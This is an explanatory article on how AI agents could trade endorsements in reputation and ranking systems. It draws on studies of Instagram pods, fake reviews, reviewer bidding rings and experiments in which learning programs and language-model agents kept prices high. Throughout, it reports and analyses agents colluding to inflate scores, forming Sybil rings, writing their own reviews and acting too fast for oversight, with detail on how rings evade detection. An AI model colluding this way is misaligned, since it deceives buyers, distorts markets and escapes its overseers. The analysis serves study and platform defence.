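# Reciprocal collusion among AI agents in reputation and ranking systems

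## What is endorsement trading, and how do people do it?

Endorsement trading means giving someone a good rating, a follow, an upvote or a similar mark of approval in return for one, regardless of the quality of what is being endorsed. People have long done it on social networks. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions such as buying, posting or rating towards a goal, now have the same opportunity.

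For example, an agent that sells translations on an open marketplace might buy a data check from another agent for a few cents and give it five stars without looking at the result. The data-checking agent then buys a short translation and leaves five stars in return. Each agent has spent about as much as it earned, and neither has used the other's work. Both have gained a perfect rating, and later customers see only the ratings.

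The example is invented, but its parts exist, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes three of them. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computation over the web in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. ERC-8004, proposed for the Ethereum blockchain three months later, sets up public registries of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183, from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release it. An endorsement is any act that raises another's score, such as a rating, upvote, follow or citation. An evaluator's approval is also an endorsement if it feeds into an agent's record.

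### How a rating turns into income

A reputation system turns past ratings or transactions into a score that others use to decide whom to trust. Gatta and colleagues model the value of that score using the level of the reputation, F, and its maturity, M, which is the amount of evidence behind it. In their model, demand for the agent's services, v(F, M), rises with both. For example, an agent with an average of 4.8 stars over 900 jobs gets more work than one with the same average over three jobs.

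A traded rating can raise both an agent's average rating and its number of ratings. If an agent has ten honest ratings that average 4.0, ten traded five-star ratings raise the average to (10 × 4.0 + 10 × 5.0) / 20 = 4.5 and double the number of ratings. An honest competitor has to find and please ten more customers to match that.

Many sites also run a ranking system, which orders participants, so a traded endorsement that moves one up moves another down. The traded endorsement can also bring in sincere ones later. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) describes how this works on Instagram. The ranking algorithm gives more exposure to posts that already have more likes and comments, and it tends to show a post to the followers of whoever engaged with it. Advertisers pay many smaller influencers according to past engagement, so the extra exposure earns them money. Most of the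 likes on a post may eventually be sincere, even though traded likes gave it its early exposure.

### Four explanations for the same data

Suppose the marketplace's records show that the translation agent and the data-checking agent have given each other five stars six times. Four different things could explain this.

Both accounts may belong to one operator, the person or firm that runs one or more agents. For example, a freelancer might register two agents under different names and have each praise the other. Accounts that one operator controls but presents as independent are called Sybil accounts. Strictly, this is not a trade, because only one party is involved. Ratings alone give little indication of whether two accounts share an operator. Evidence of common control would settle the question, such as a shared source of funds, a shared server, or earnings that end up in the same wallet.

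Agents run by separate operators can also agree to trade endorsements. For example, one agent sends a message offering five stars for five stars, and the other accepts. They are then a ring, meaning a group of two or more separate participants who trade endorsements. Because they stated their agreement, this is explicit collusion. The evidence for it is such a message, or a set of group rules that both sides accepted. Proof that the operators are separate also matters, since one operator could script the whole conversation between two of its own accounts.

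Agents can also exchange praise without a deal. The data-checking agent may have noticed a generous rating, come across the rater's listing a week later, and rated it generously in return. This is direct reciprocity, or helping those who have helped you, and it may be no more than courtesy. It becomes tacit collusion when each side's response to the other sustains the exchange without either having said so, for example because each would stop praising if the other did. A lack of messages is weak evidence that there was no deal, because the agents may have talked somewhere else. A researcher can get better evidence by giving some agents an unearned five-star rating and others none, then comparing how each group rates the giver, or by withholding one side's ratings and watching whether the other side's stop.

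Finally, the two agents may simply like similar work. Both produce tidy, well-documented output, and each rates the other as it would any stranger who did the same. An investigator could test this by hiding the seller's name, or preventing the seller from returning the rating, and checking whether the agents still give five stars.

Real cases do not always fit just one of these categories. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five businesses that sold Instagram popularity to customers who handed over their passwords. Three of them used each customer's account to follow and like large numbers of strangers, expecting some to reciprocate without any agreement. The other two pooled their customers' accounts and had them like and follow one another. This is a ring, because the customers are separate people who chose to join, but one company controls every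 account in the pool, so from the outside the traffic can look like a Sybil operation.

### How people organise it

Conference reviewers who trade scores and the users of eBay's two-way feedback offer human precedents, but the fullest records come from social networks.

The simplest arrangement is the follow-back ring, whose members promise to follow anyone who follows them. On X (formerly Twitter), they find one another through hashtags such as #FollowBack and #F4F. Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024), in *#TeamFollowBack*, tested which accounts behave this way. They used five blank accounts, with random strings for names, no photo and no posts, to follow 4,246 randomly chosen active users, and 142 (3.3%) followed back. In a second sample, which started from the followers of 15 of those accounts, 39% followed back. Nobody could have followed a blank profile for its content, so the design rules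 out shared taste. It would also be easy to use with AI agents. However, it does not show whether an account had agreed to follow back. Many of the accounts may have done so without a person deciding each time. When the researchers followed them again from profiles named "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK", with a stop sign for a picture, 44% still returned the follow.

Elmas and colleagues also sorted the accounts into 12 communities and measured the reciprocity rate of each, here the share of links that run in both directions. The rate was at least 97% in all but one. In the Greek and Korean communities, people almost always followed each other, but at most 14% of the accounts had followed the blank profiles back. They may have traded follows selectively, or they may have been friends or political allies, and the mutual links are not enough to tell which.

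It is easy to recruit people into these rings, often through shared politics. Supporters of the Turkish government gathered under a hashtag meaning "nationalist accounts are together", and American Democrats gathered under #FBR, for "Follow Back Resistance". It is harder to stop members from cheating. All three reciprocity businesses that DeKoven and colleagues examined offered an unfollow function that let customers drop the accounts they had followed and keep the followers they had gained. X suspended only 6.3% of the follow-back accounts over two years.

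An engagement pod is a group, usually hosted on the messaging service Telegram, whose members like and comment on one another's Instagram posts. Pods deal with cheating by requiring members to engage with others' posts before submitting their own. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied nine pods with 21,068 identified Instagram users. In most of the pods, members had to like and write a meaningful comment on the last five posts that others had submitted. An algorithm enforced the rule. Six pods accepted members with any interests but required a minimum number of followers, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The other three restricted the topic, for instance to travel and food.

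Pods were easy to join. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) found them through ordinary Google searches and collected 1.8 million posts from pods on Telegram, covering 432 pods and 111,455 Instagram users. Half the pods had 156 members or fewer, while the largest had 17,301. Bots could remove anyone who didn't do the required liking and commenting, so strangers could trade at scale without trusting each other.

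In the queue, a member comments on the five posts before their own and receives comments from the people who submit the next five, who are mostly different people. This is closer to indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others, and here the bot checks that they have. A pod can therefore have a low reciprocity rate between pairs even when every member trades every day. A search for mutual links would find a follow-back ring but could easily miss a pod.

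Two studies found that members got more engagement after they started using pods. Weerasinghe and colleagues compared 517 users' posts from before they first used a pod with later posts that, according to a classifier, had not gone through one. Comments at least doubled for 70% of the users, and the average rise was five-fold. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar averaged over all of a member's posts and found a smaller change: after joining, likes per post rose from 502 to 960 and comments from 21 to 43. Neither study assigned people to pods at random, and people may well join just as their accounts are taking off. The obligatory comments can explain very little of the doubling that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar found, because members in their main sample submitted an average of only 12 of their more than 700 posts to the nine pods. The rest would have to come from wider exposure, other pods, or growth that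 would have happened anyway.

The same researchers also measured whether commenters shared the poster's interests, by converting hashtags, photos and text into numerical vectors and comparing them. In pods open to all topics, commenters' interests were barely closer to the poster's than those of random users. An advertiser who paid for that engagement as though it were natural got 3–18% of the value of natural engagement, compared with 60–85% in topic pods. Comparing interests can therefore expose trading among people with unrelated interests, but it is much less useful when the members of a ring share interests.

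Outside enforcement against pods has been patchy. Facebook, Instagram's owner, removed ten of them from its own site in 2018. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans buying and selling fake indicators of influence, but Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar note that it does not directly cover pods, presumably because members exchange likes rather than money. DeKoven and colleagues studied five commercial services that did charge money, and estimated that three of them together took in more than $1 million a month. The services soon found ways around Instagram's visible blocks on their actions, but were far less likely to react when it quietly removed the follows and likes a day later.

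Fake reviews are a related trade in which the seller pays money instead of returning an endorsement. They provide the best evidence on how manipulated scores affect sales. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. It found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, with about 16,000 members each on average, though many people probably belonged to several. Sellers asked the reviewer to find the product by keyword, because a direct link might alert Amazon, then to buy it, wait ten days and post a five-star review. The seller then refunded the reviewer through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. As in the pods, reviewers do the favour before they are rewarded, but no bot guarantees the reward.

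Weekly reviews roughly doubled once sellers began recruiting reviewers, and average ratings rose too, then fell back within two to four weeks. To test whether the reviews themselves drove sales, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews en masse. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions never got the boost, so they served as a comparison group. The other manipulated products rose significantly in sales rank relative to this group. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for young products, which suggests that disappointed customers were correcting inflated ratings. Amazon eventually deleted a large share of these products' reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, when sellers had already gained most of the benefit.

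*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes fake-review brokers who still recruit openly through Facebook. It also reports that reviews strongly influence about 70% of consumers. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating, among other things, whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, but it has made no finding against the company.

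### What changes when the traders are AI agents

In a human ring, five meaningful comments take a person a few minutes to write, and a fake review requires a purchase and a ten-day wait. An agent can write the comments in seconds, at almost no cost, and fit each one to the post. Tailored comments also remove a clue to collusion. The classifier that Weerasinghe and colleagues built relied on generic praise, such as "great" and "nice", and its mistakes included pods that demanded longer or more relevant comments.

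A conventional platform can ask for identity documents or a verified means of payment, and it can ban cheaters. On a permissionless blockchain, as Gatta and colleagues point out, anyone can easily create a new identity and drop the old one after misconduct. One operator could therefore fill an entire pod. Shared wallets or servers might reveal a common owner, but an operator can easily set up many of those too, which makes it harder to distinguish one operator rating itself from a ring of separate agents.

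Agents can also trade endorsements around the clock. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which discusses markets where AI agents deal with one another, notes that such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for human oversight in real time. A ring could form, raise its members' scores and dissolve between two inspections. Timing is also less useful to investigators, because it is ordinary for an agent to return a follow within seconds at four in the morning, behaviour that would suggest a bot on a site used by people.

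Agents with unrelated operators may run on the same model, which makes them more alike than the members of any human pod. Two copies with similar instructions could, without communicating, settle on the same habit, such as repaying a good rating. They might also rate each other's work highly because it resembles their own. When the agents are copies of one model, both explanations should therefore be tested before anyone infers a deal from matching behaviour.

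An agent can repay a favour only if it has some record of it, so an operator can try to prevent endorsement trading by erasing the agent's memory between tasks. This may not be enough on a marketplace with public ratings, because the agent can look up who has praised it. The operator can also read the agent's memory and, if it keeps logs, the agent's messages to other agents, where an offer to trade five-star ratings may appear in plain text. A marketplace that receives only the ratings cannot see that offer, and an operator who earns more from the higher score has little reason to look for it.

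## When does trading endorsements pay?

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, do equally good work and compete for one job. The client hires the agent with the most endorsements and breaks ties by drawing lots. If no agent has any endorsements, each has a 1/4 chance.

If A and B endorse each other, they tie for first place, so each has a 1/2 chance of winning and C and D have none. But A can do better by accepting B's endorsement and giving nothing in return, because A is then the only agent with an endorsement and is certain to win.

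The table gives the expected payoffs for A and B when C and D do not trade endorsements. Getting the job adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and giving an endorsement subtracts k.

| | B endorses A | B does not endorse A |
|---|---|---|
| A endorses B | A: 1/2 − k, B: 1/2 − k | A: −k, B: 1 |
| A does not endorse B | A: 1, B: −k | A: 1/4, B: 1/4 |

A does better by withholding its endorsement, whatever B does. If B endorses, A gets 1 by withholding and 1/2 − k by endorsing. If B does not, A gets 1/4 by withholding and −k by endorsing, because B then gets the job. The same reasoning applies to B, so both withhold and each gets 1/4. If k is below 1/4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would get more by endorsing each other.

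Suppose A and B trade anyway. C and D then have no chance of the job unless they trade too. If they do, all four are back to a 1/4 chance, and each is worse off by k.

The two pairs face a second prisoner's dilemma with each other. A pair gains by trading whether or not the other pair does. Each member gets 1/2 − k instead of 1/4 if the other pair stays honest, and 1/4 − k instead of 0 if it trades. Yet all four agents would be better off if nobody traded. Competition between pairs therefore encourages trading, even though the temptation to cheat within a pair discourages it.

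Riker and Brams (1973) found a similar paradox in legislatures, where members trade votes. Each trade helps the traders and may hurt everyone else, and when everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off. They thought occasional vote trading was probably good for society. In the contest for one job, even occasional trading has no such benefit, because C and D lose exactly what A and B gain, and whatever A and B give up to endorse each other is wasted.

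Trading also makes the scores less informative. Suppose C does the best work, and satisfied customers have given C three endorsements and the other agents one each. If every agent then trades one endorsement, C still leads four to two. But if A finds four partners and C finds none, A leads five to three and the client hires a worse agent. As trading grows, the score increasingly measures how many partners an agent has found. On a five-star scale, the average also stops distinguishing good agents from the rest once most agents average close to five stars.

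### When a ring helps its members and when it hurts them

Some rings may do good. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar built a model of Instagram pods in which each influencer's topic is a point on a circle. An influencer who engages with another's post shows it to their own followers, who value it less the further apart the two topics are. The influencer bears the whole loss of followers' attention but gets only part of the benefit, since the rest goes to whoever made the post. Without a pod, influencers therefore engage too little, stopping at topics less than 45 degrees away when everyone together would gain from engagement out to 45 degrees or more. A pod that made members engage slightly more widely could leave members, followers and advertisers better off.

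Advertisers in the model pay for the amount of engagement and cannot see where it came from. If there are many small pods and advertising pays well enough, each pod does best by requiring members to engage with everyone, whatever the topic. The average match between engager and post is then zero, so the engagement is pure noise. Advertisers know that some of what they buy is noise and pay less for all of it. Even pod members would prefer fewer pods, but no single pod gains by holding back, because its effect on the price is negligible. Unrestricted pods disappear from the model if advertisers can observe the quality of engagement.

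In an extension of the model, influencers with large audiences may stay out of pods because they would give away more attention than they got back. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar use this to explain why pods set a minimum number of followers. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* models a one-to-one version of the exchange, called attention bartering, in which two users become each other's audience, and reports surveys of Twitter and Instagram users that support it. If a marketplace gives more weight to endorsements from established agents, the same reasoning suggests that agents will mostly trade with others of similar standing.

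### What changes when partners meet again

Two agents on a marketplace may deal with each other many times, so one that cheats today can lose endorsements later. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes a standard way to weigh the gain from cheating against the later loss. In each round of the donation game, both players decide at the same time whether to help each other. If helping means endorsing, each endorsement adds b to the receiver's payoff and subtracts c from the giver's, where b is larger than c. If both endorse, each gets b − c. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one endorses, that agent gets −c and the other gets b.

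Assume that an agent stops endorsing a cheat for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a participant values the next round relative to this one. An agent that keeps trading gets

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats gets b now and nothing afterwards. Trading is at least as good as cheating if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

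δ ≥ c/b.

The discount factor δ reflects both patience and the chance of another round. If an agent gives next week's income the same weight as this week's, δ is the probability that the two agents will deal with each other again.

Suppose receiving an endorsement is worth b = 10 and giving one lowers the giver's payoff by 2. Trading can then hold when δ is at least 0.2. If a language model writes the text and the loss falls to 1, the threshold falls to 0.1. Suppose the chance of another round is 15%, so δ = 0.15. With a loss of 2, continued trading is worth 8/0.85 = 9.4, so cheating, which is worth 10, is better. With a loss of 1, continued trading is worth 9/0.85 = 10.6, and trading holds. Using a language model can therefore let agents trade with partners they will rarely meet again. But both thresholds are low, and partners who deal with each other regularly would clear either one.

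The cost c includes everything the endorser gives up, which between direct competitors is much more than k, the effort of writing the endorsement. In the contest for one job, A halves its own chance of winning by endorsing B. If the contest repeats every week, trading earns A 1/2 − k each time, while cheating earns 1 once and 1/4 from then on. Trading then holds only if δ is at least (2 + 4k)/3, which is 2/3 even when k is zero. Collusion is therefore harder to sustain between rivals for the same work than between agents that sell different things, such as the translation and data-checking agents in the earlier example.

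Meeting this condition makes a stable trade possible but does not guarantee one. If neither agent expects an endorsement from the other, neither has a reason to start. Trading also fails if the agents know which round is last, because neither has a reason to endorse in that round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Members of a pod may never meet the same partner twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which players change partners every round and no pair meets again. If only the two players in a round know what happened, self-interested players never help. If everyone can see what happened, or if the recipient posts a public report, helping can last when δ is at least c/b, the same threshold as for a fixed pair. The game involves real help, but the arithmetic is the same for false praise, so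 a ring of strangers can be as stable as a pair if its members can see who has given and who has not. In the Telegram pods, a bot checks whether members have given.

The arithmetic is also the same whether the agents agreed to trade or simply respond to each other's ratings, because it depends only on what happens after someone cheats. With Sybil accounts, however, one operator controls both sides, collects both benefits and bears both costs, so the operator gains from mutual praise whenever b exceeds c, however unlikely another round is. In the contest for one job, the operator would do better to have only B endorse A, since a returned endorsement adds cost without improving the chance of winning. Agents that endorse each other because they have similar tastes need no future reward, so the condition does not apply to them either.

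### Strangers who trade conference reviews

Before a large computer science conference assigns papers, reviewers bid on them by declaring which ones they would like to review. Software then combines the bids with a score for how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers offer to bid on a stranger's paper and score it highly if the stranger does the same. Such a deal would be explicit collusion. The posts appear every submission season, but they do not show how many offers end in a trade.

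Xing and Brian model the arrangement as a game with four stages:

1. A reviewer posts an offer. The conference may see the post and punish its author, and the person who replies may be gathering evidence.
2. One of the two reveals a submission number first, which is proof of intent. The other can send a real number back, send a fake one, or report the first to the conference.
3. Each decides whether to bid on the other's paper. Bids are private, and a bid only raises the chance of getting the paper.
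4. A reviewer who gets the partner's paper chooses between an inflated score and an honest one.

Xing and Brian prove that in a one-shot game, where two reviewers will never deal with each other again, no trade is the only stable outcome, however much a publication is worth. Working backwards from the last stage shows why. Inflating a score takes effort and risks punishment, and it does not change the score the partner gives the reviewer's own paper. Honest reviewing is therefore better whatever the partner does. A reviewer who expects an honest score in return has no reason to spend a bid. If no bids will follow, posting a submission number brings only the risk of exposure.

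They attribute the posts to features of the real setting that the one-shot game leaves out. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they learn whether a partner assigned to the paper kept the deal. Another major deadline comes every two or three months. The groups where people recruit partners persist from one conference to the next, and members can name anyone who breaks a deal.

With repeated rounds, the condition is a more detailed version of c/b. Let b be the value of one inflated review, r the chance that a bid leads to an assignment, e the effort of writing a convincing inflated review, d the chance that the conference detects it, s the punishment, and h the cost of using up a bid. A partner gains rb per round on average and pays r(ds + e) + h. Theorem 4 states that grim trigger sustains the trade if and only if δ is at least

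δ* = (ds + e)/b + h/(rb).

Xing and Brian assume a discount factor of 0.85, a punishment five times the value b of an inflated review, and a bid cost of 0.02b. They put the effort of writing a review at 0.40b by hand and 0.08b with a language model. If a bid succeeds two times in three and the conference detects one inflated review in ten, the threshold for reviews written by hand is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.93. This is above the discount factor, so the partnership fails. With a language model, the threshold is 0.50 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.61, which is below the discount factor, so the partnership holds.

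Solving the same condition for the detection rate shows how much detection a partnership can survive (Theorem 10):

d ≤ (δb − e − h/r)/s.

Once the detection rate d exceeds (b − e − h/r)/s, no discount factor is high enough to sustain the trade. With the same numbers, this limit is about 8% for reviews written by hand and 15% for those written with a language model. Below the limit, a better detector may catch more people without making the arrangement unprofitable. In a simulated population of 20,000 agents, trading broke down at a detection rate of 7.9%, compared with the 11.3% the formula predicted for the settings used. The simulated limit was lower because a larger number of colluders compete for the same review slots and are easier to spot.

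The simulation also measured how the effort of writing a review affects collusion. When people wrote reviews by hand, 68% of the population could sustain a trade. With a language model, the share was 92%. If researchers draft the reviews of their own papers and their partners only submit them, the effort falls to zero and the share reaches 95%. The 68% figure depends on how much people are assumed to differ in the value they place on a publication. It ranged from 52% to 87% as Xing and Brian varied this assumption, but reducing the effort still favoured collusion throughout that range. The most profitable number of partners also rose, from 4.6 to 8.6, as effort fell from the hand-written level to zero.

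An AI agent that sells services can take an obvious shortcut by writing its own five-star review and sending it to the buyer's agent to post.

### How partners police each other

A reviewer can see the score a partner gave but not whether the partner bid. A partner who never gets the paper may have bid and been unlucky, or may not have bid at all. Theorem 4 assumes that the arrangement ends one round after a partner withholds a bid, but a rule that strict would also end many partnerships in which the partner did bid.

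Xing and Brian therefore consider a more patient rule, in which a reviewer drops a partner who has failed to get the paper n times in a row. A partner who secretly stops bidding can receive favours for n rounds without returning them, so the rule deters cheating only if δⁿ ≥ δ*, which puts an upper limit on n. But n cannot be too small either, because a loyal partner has a probability of (1 − r)ⁿ of failing n times in a row and being dropped by mistake.

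When a bid succeeds 67% of the time, as it did for the best-disguised colluders in the simulation, a reviewer can wait n rounds before dropping a partner, for any n from 3 to 5. When the success rate falls to 31%, as it did under randomised assignment, the reviewer must wait at least 7 rounds to avoid dropping too many loyal partners, but no more than 5 to avoid inviting cheating. No value of n meets both conditions, so the partners can no longer police each other.

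Trust also matters before the first bid, because whoever reveals a submission number first risks being reported. Let W be the value of a lasting partnership and L the loss from being reported. Revealing first makes sense only if the other person is genuine with probability at least L/(W + L), a threshold that falls as the partnership becomes more valuable. The threshold is 57% at the settings Xing and Brian used, and 63% once their simulation allows for competition among colluders.

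### How much harm a ring does

To estimate the harm, Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions, three reviews per paper and a 25% acceptance rate. Trading with one partner raised a participant's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in rings of four. In larger rings, members increasingly competed for the same review slots.

When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most elaborate strategy, they pushed out 70 honest papers, about one in twenty of those that would have been accepted. These reviewers hid their trades among ordinary bids, arranged them in a ring and manipulated the expertise scores. Pairs that only disguised their bids displaced 51. The mean quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002 standard deviations of submission quality, because inflated reviews mostly tipped decisions close to the cut-off, where the papers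 that gained and lost places were almost equally good. A conference that tracked only average quality would therefore miss the collusion.

These figures come from a simulation because no conference publishes its bids. Xing and Brian took the size, scores and acceptance rate from public conference data, but had to assume the punishment and other drawbacks of trading. The near-zero effect on quality also depends on the setting. With only three reviews per paper, one or two inflated scores can rarely get a bad submission accepted. On a marketplace with no limit on the number of ratings, a poor agent could keep trading until it overtook a much better one.

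### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

A partner can cut off a cheat for good only if the cheat cannot return under a new name. Cheats can do so on the open blockchains that Gatta and colleagues describe. Suppose a cheat can start again each round at a cost of f and immediately find another partner. It gets b in the first round and b − f in every later one, while an agent that keeps its deals gets b − c every round. Trading holds only if δf is at least c.

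An agent that starts again under a new identity loses its ratings, so one with 900 completed jobs has far more to lose than one with three. A ring can protect itself by making new members endorse first, as the Telegram pods do. Without such a rule, separate agents find it harder to sustain a ring on a site where new identities are easy to get. Mutual praise on such a site is therefore more likely to come from Sybil accounts than it is on a site that checks identities.

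Agents also need a record of who has cheated. Zhu and colleagues tested this with eight language models, in a game where helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. The four reasoning models never helped when agents could not read reports about one another, but helped in 69% to 100% of rounds when reports were public.

In theory, a ring with changing partners can be as stable as a fixed pair. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that cooperation was much harder to sustain when partners changed. Averaged over four games, agents that kept the same partner achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperating. Agents that changed partners every round achieved 32% when they could see each new partner's recent record, and 23% when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. If agents on a marketplace behave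 the same way, pairs should be easier to sustain than pods. However, the agents in these games played for points and did not trade endorsements.

Partners can police a deal more easily when ratings are public and named than they can at a conference, where a lottery determines whether a promised favour can be delivered. They can also exchange one small rating at a time, so whoever goes first risks little. But public information can also reduce the benefit of a traded rating. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the reports with their own experience. A buyer hiring an agent for the first time has no such experience.

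The remaining assumption is that agents best-respond, meaning that each does what is best for itself given what the others do. In one-shot games, where players never meet again, the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested came close to this. They almost always refused to cooperate, as the theory predicts for players who care only about their own points.

The evidence from repeated games is less clear. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 70%, 80% or 90%, and this made little difference to agents with a fixed partner. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 2, so the threshold c/b was 0.5 and trading could hold at all three settings. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents ignored the future. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates the thresholds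 for several games but also sets the chance of another round above them, and uses games of a fixed length for comparison. Testing the condition directly would require settings on both sides of the threshold.

Some results contradict the theory. When partners changed every round, the agents that Tewolde and colleagues studied cooperated more as the chance of another round fell, although the theory predicts they would cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, as the theory predicts, especially among reasoning models. But GPT-4o mini, an older chat model, helped in 96% of rounds in a game with public reports and a known end, where a self-interested player would never help.

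Both groups of researchers also told their agents to maximise their own points, and Zhu and colleagues told each agent that it was rational and far-sighted. An agent with an ordinary instruction, such as to win more translation work, would first have to notice that it could trade endorsements. Once it had started, it might not stop when trading no longer benefited it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that most pairs of agents went on approving each other after the reward for doing so had ended. If agents behave this way, raising the cost of an endorsement might prevent new rings without breaking up existing ones.

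## What does research on price collusion tell us?

Two sellers who keep their prices high face much the same problem as two agents who trade endorsements. Each seller could gain today by undercutting the other, but may lose more later if the other responds. Since 2020, economists have run controlled experiments in which programs set the prices, showing how collusion can arise without anyone asking for it.

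### How two simple programs learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers. Each product cost 1 to make. In every period, both sellers chose at the same time from 15 possible prices. If each seller cared only about the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

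Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error:

1. The program keeps a table of values. It has a row for each pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the previous period (225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now.
2. In each period it usually picks the price with the highest value in the current row. Sometimes it picks at random instead, but less and less often as time passes.
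3. It then updates the value of the price it picked:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α is the weight given to the latest result, and δ is the discount factor, which was 0.95. Each row stands for the previous period's prices, so a program can learn to respond to a price cut. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

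Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by comparing the sellers' profit with the two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means full collusion. Over 1,000 pairs of sellers, Δ averaged 0.85.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers waited until both programs had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the original level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

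The sellers also competed when theory predicted they would. Lowering δ to 0.35, so that future profit mattered little, reduced Δ to 0.16. Sellers that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish rivals, also gained little.

This is an early result on very simple learning programs. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,000 years at one price change a day, although their prices began to rise much earlier.

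### Were the programs really punishing price cuts?

Calvano and colleagues use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which high prices count as collusion only if sellers reward each other for keeping to them and punish each other for departing. Otherwise, the sellers may have failed to discover that a price cut would raise their profits. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices without any punishment. In the model in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), the prices of sellers who care only about current profit repeatedly drift up to collusive levels and then fall back.

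Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment claim directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market and saw the same pattern after a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and tested the same sellers further.

One test forced a seller to raise its price, which should benefit its rival, but in 960 pairs the rival cut its own price. This does not rule out punishment, because a strict rule might punish any price change. But *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that Epivent and Lambin (2024) saw the same reaction even in programs that had learned prices below the competitive level and so had no collusion to protect.

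The return to high prices was also less informative than it looked. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

The most damaging test was whether a seller could profit by abandoning the high price. Cutting the price for a single period lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable departure from the high price, over as many periods as necessary, against each rival's fixed strategy. It increased the seller's payoff by 17.5% on average. The sellers had kept prices high because they had never tried this departure. Calvano and colleagues had reported that neither seller could do better in about half of their sessions, but the two teams trained their programs somewhat differently.

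Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had trained with different partners. The amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%, so most of what a seller had learned worked only with its original partner.

Calvano and colleagues found one result that is hard to explain without punishment. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. If prices were only drifting back to a stable level, they would be expected to start rising at once. But punishment is a poor deterrent if it leaves a profitable way to cheat. The high prices are well established, but researchers still disagree about what causes them.

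### What happens when language models set the prices?

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

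The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. They told the agent in one prompt not to do anything that undermines profitability, and in the other that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, but its profits were lower than the earlier model's, corresponding to a Δ of about 0.43.

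Prompt wording also mattered in auctions where two agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should leave such bidders with almost no profit. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit on average, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

To find out why the pricing agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Concern about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices.

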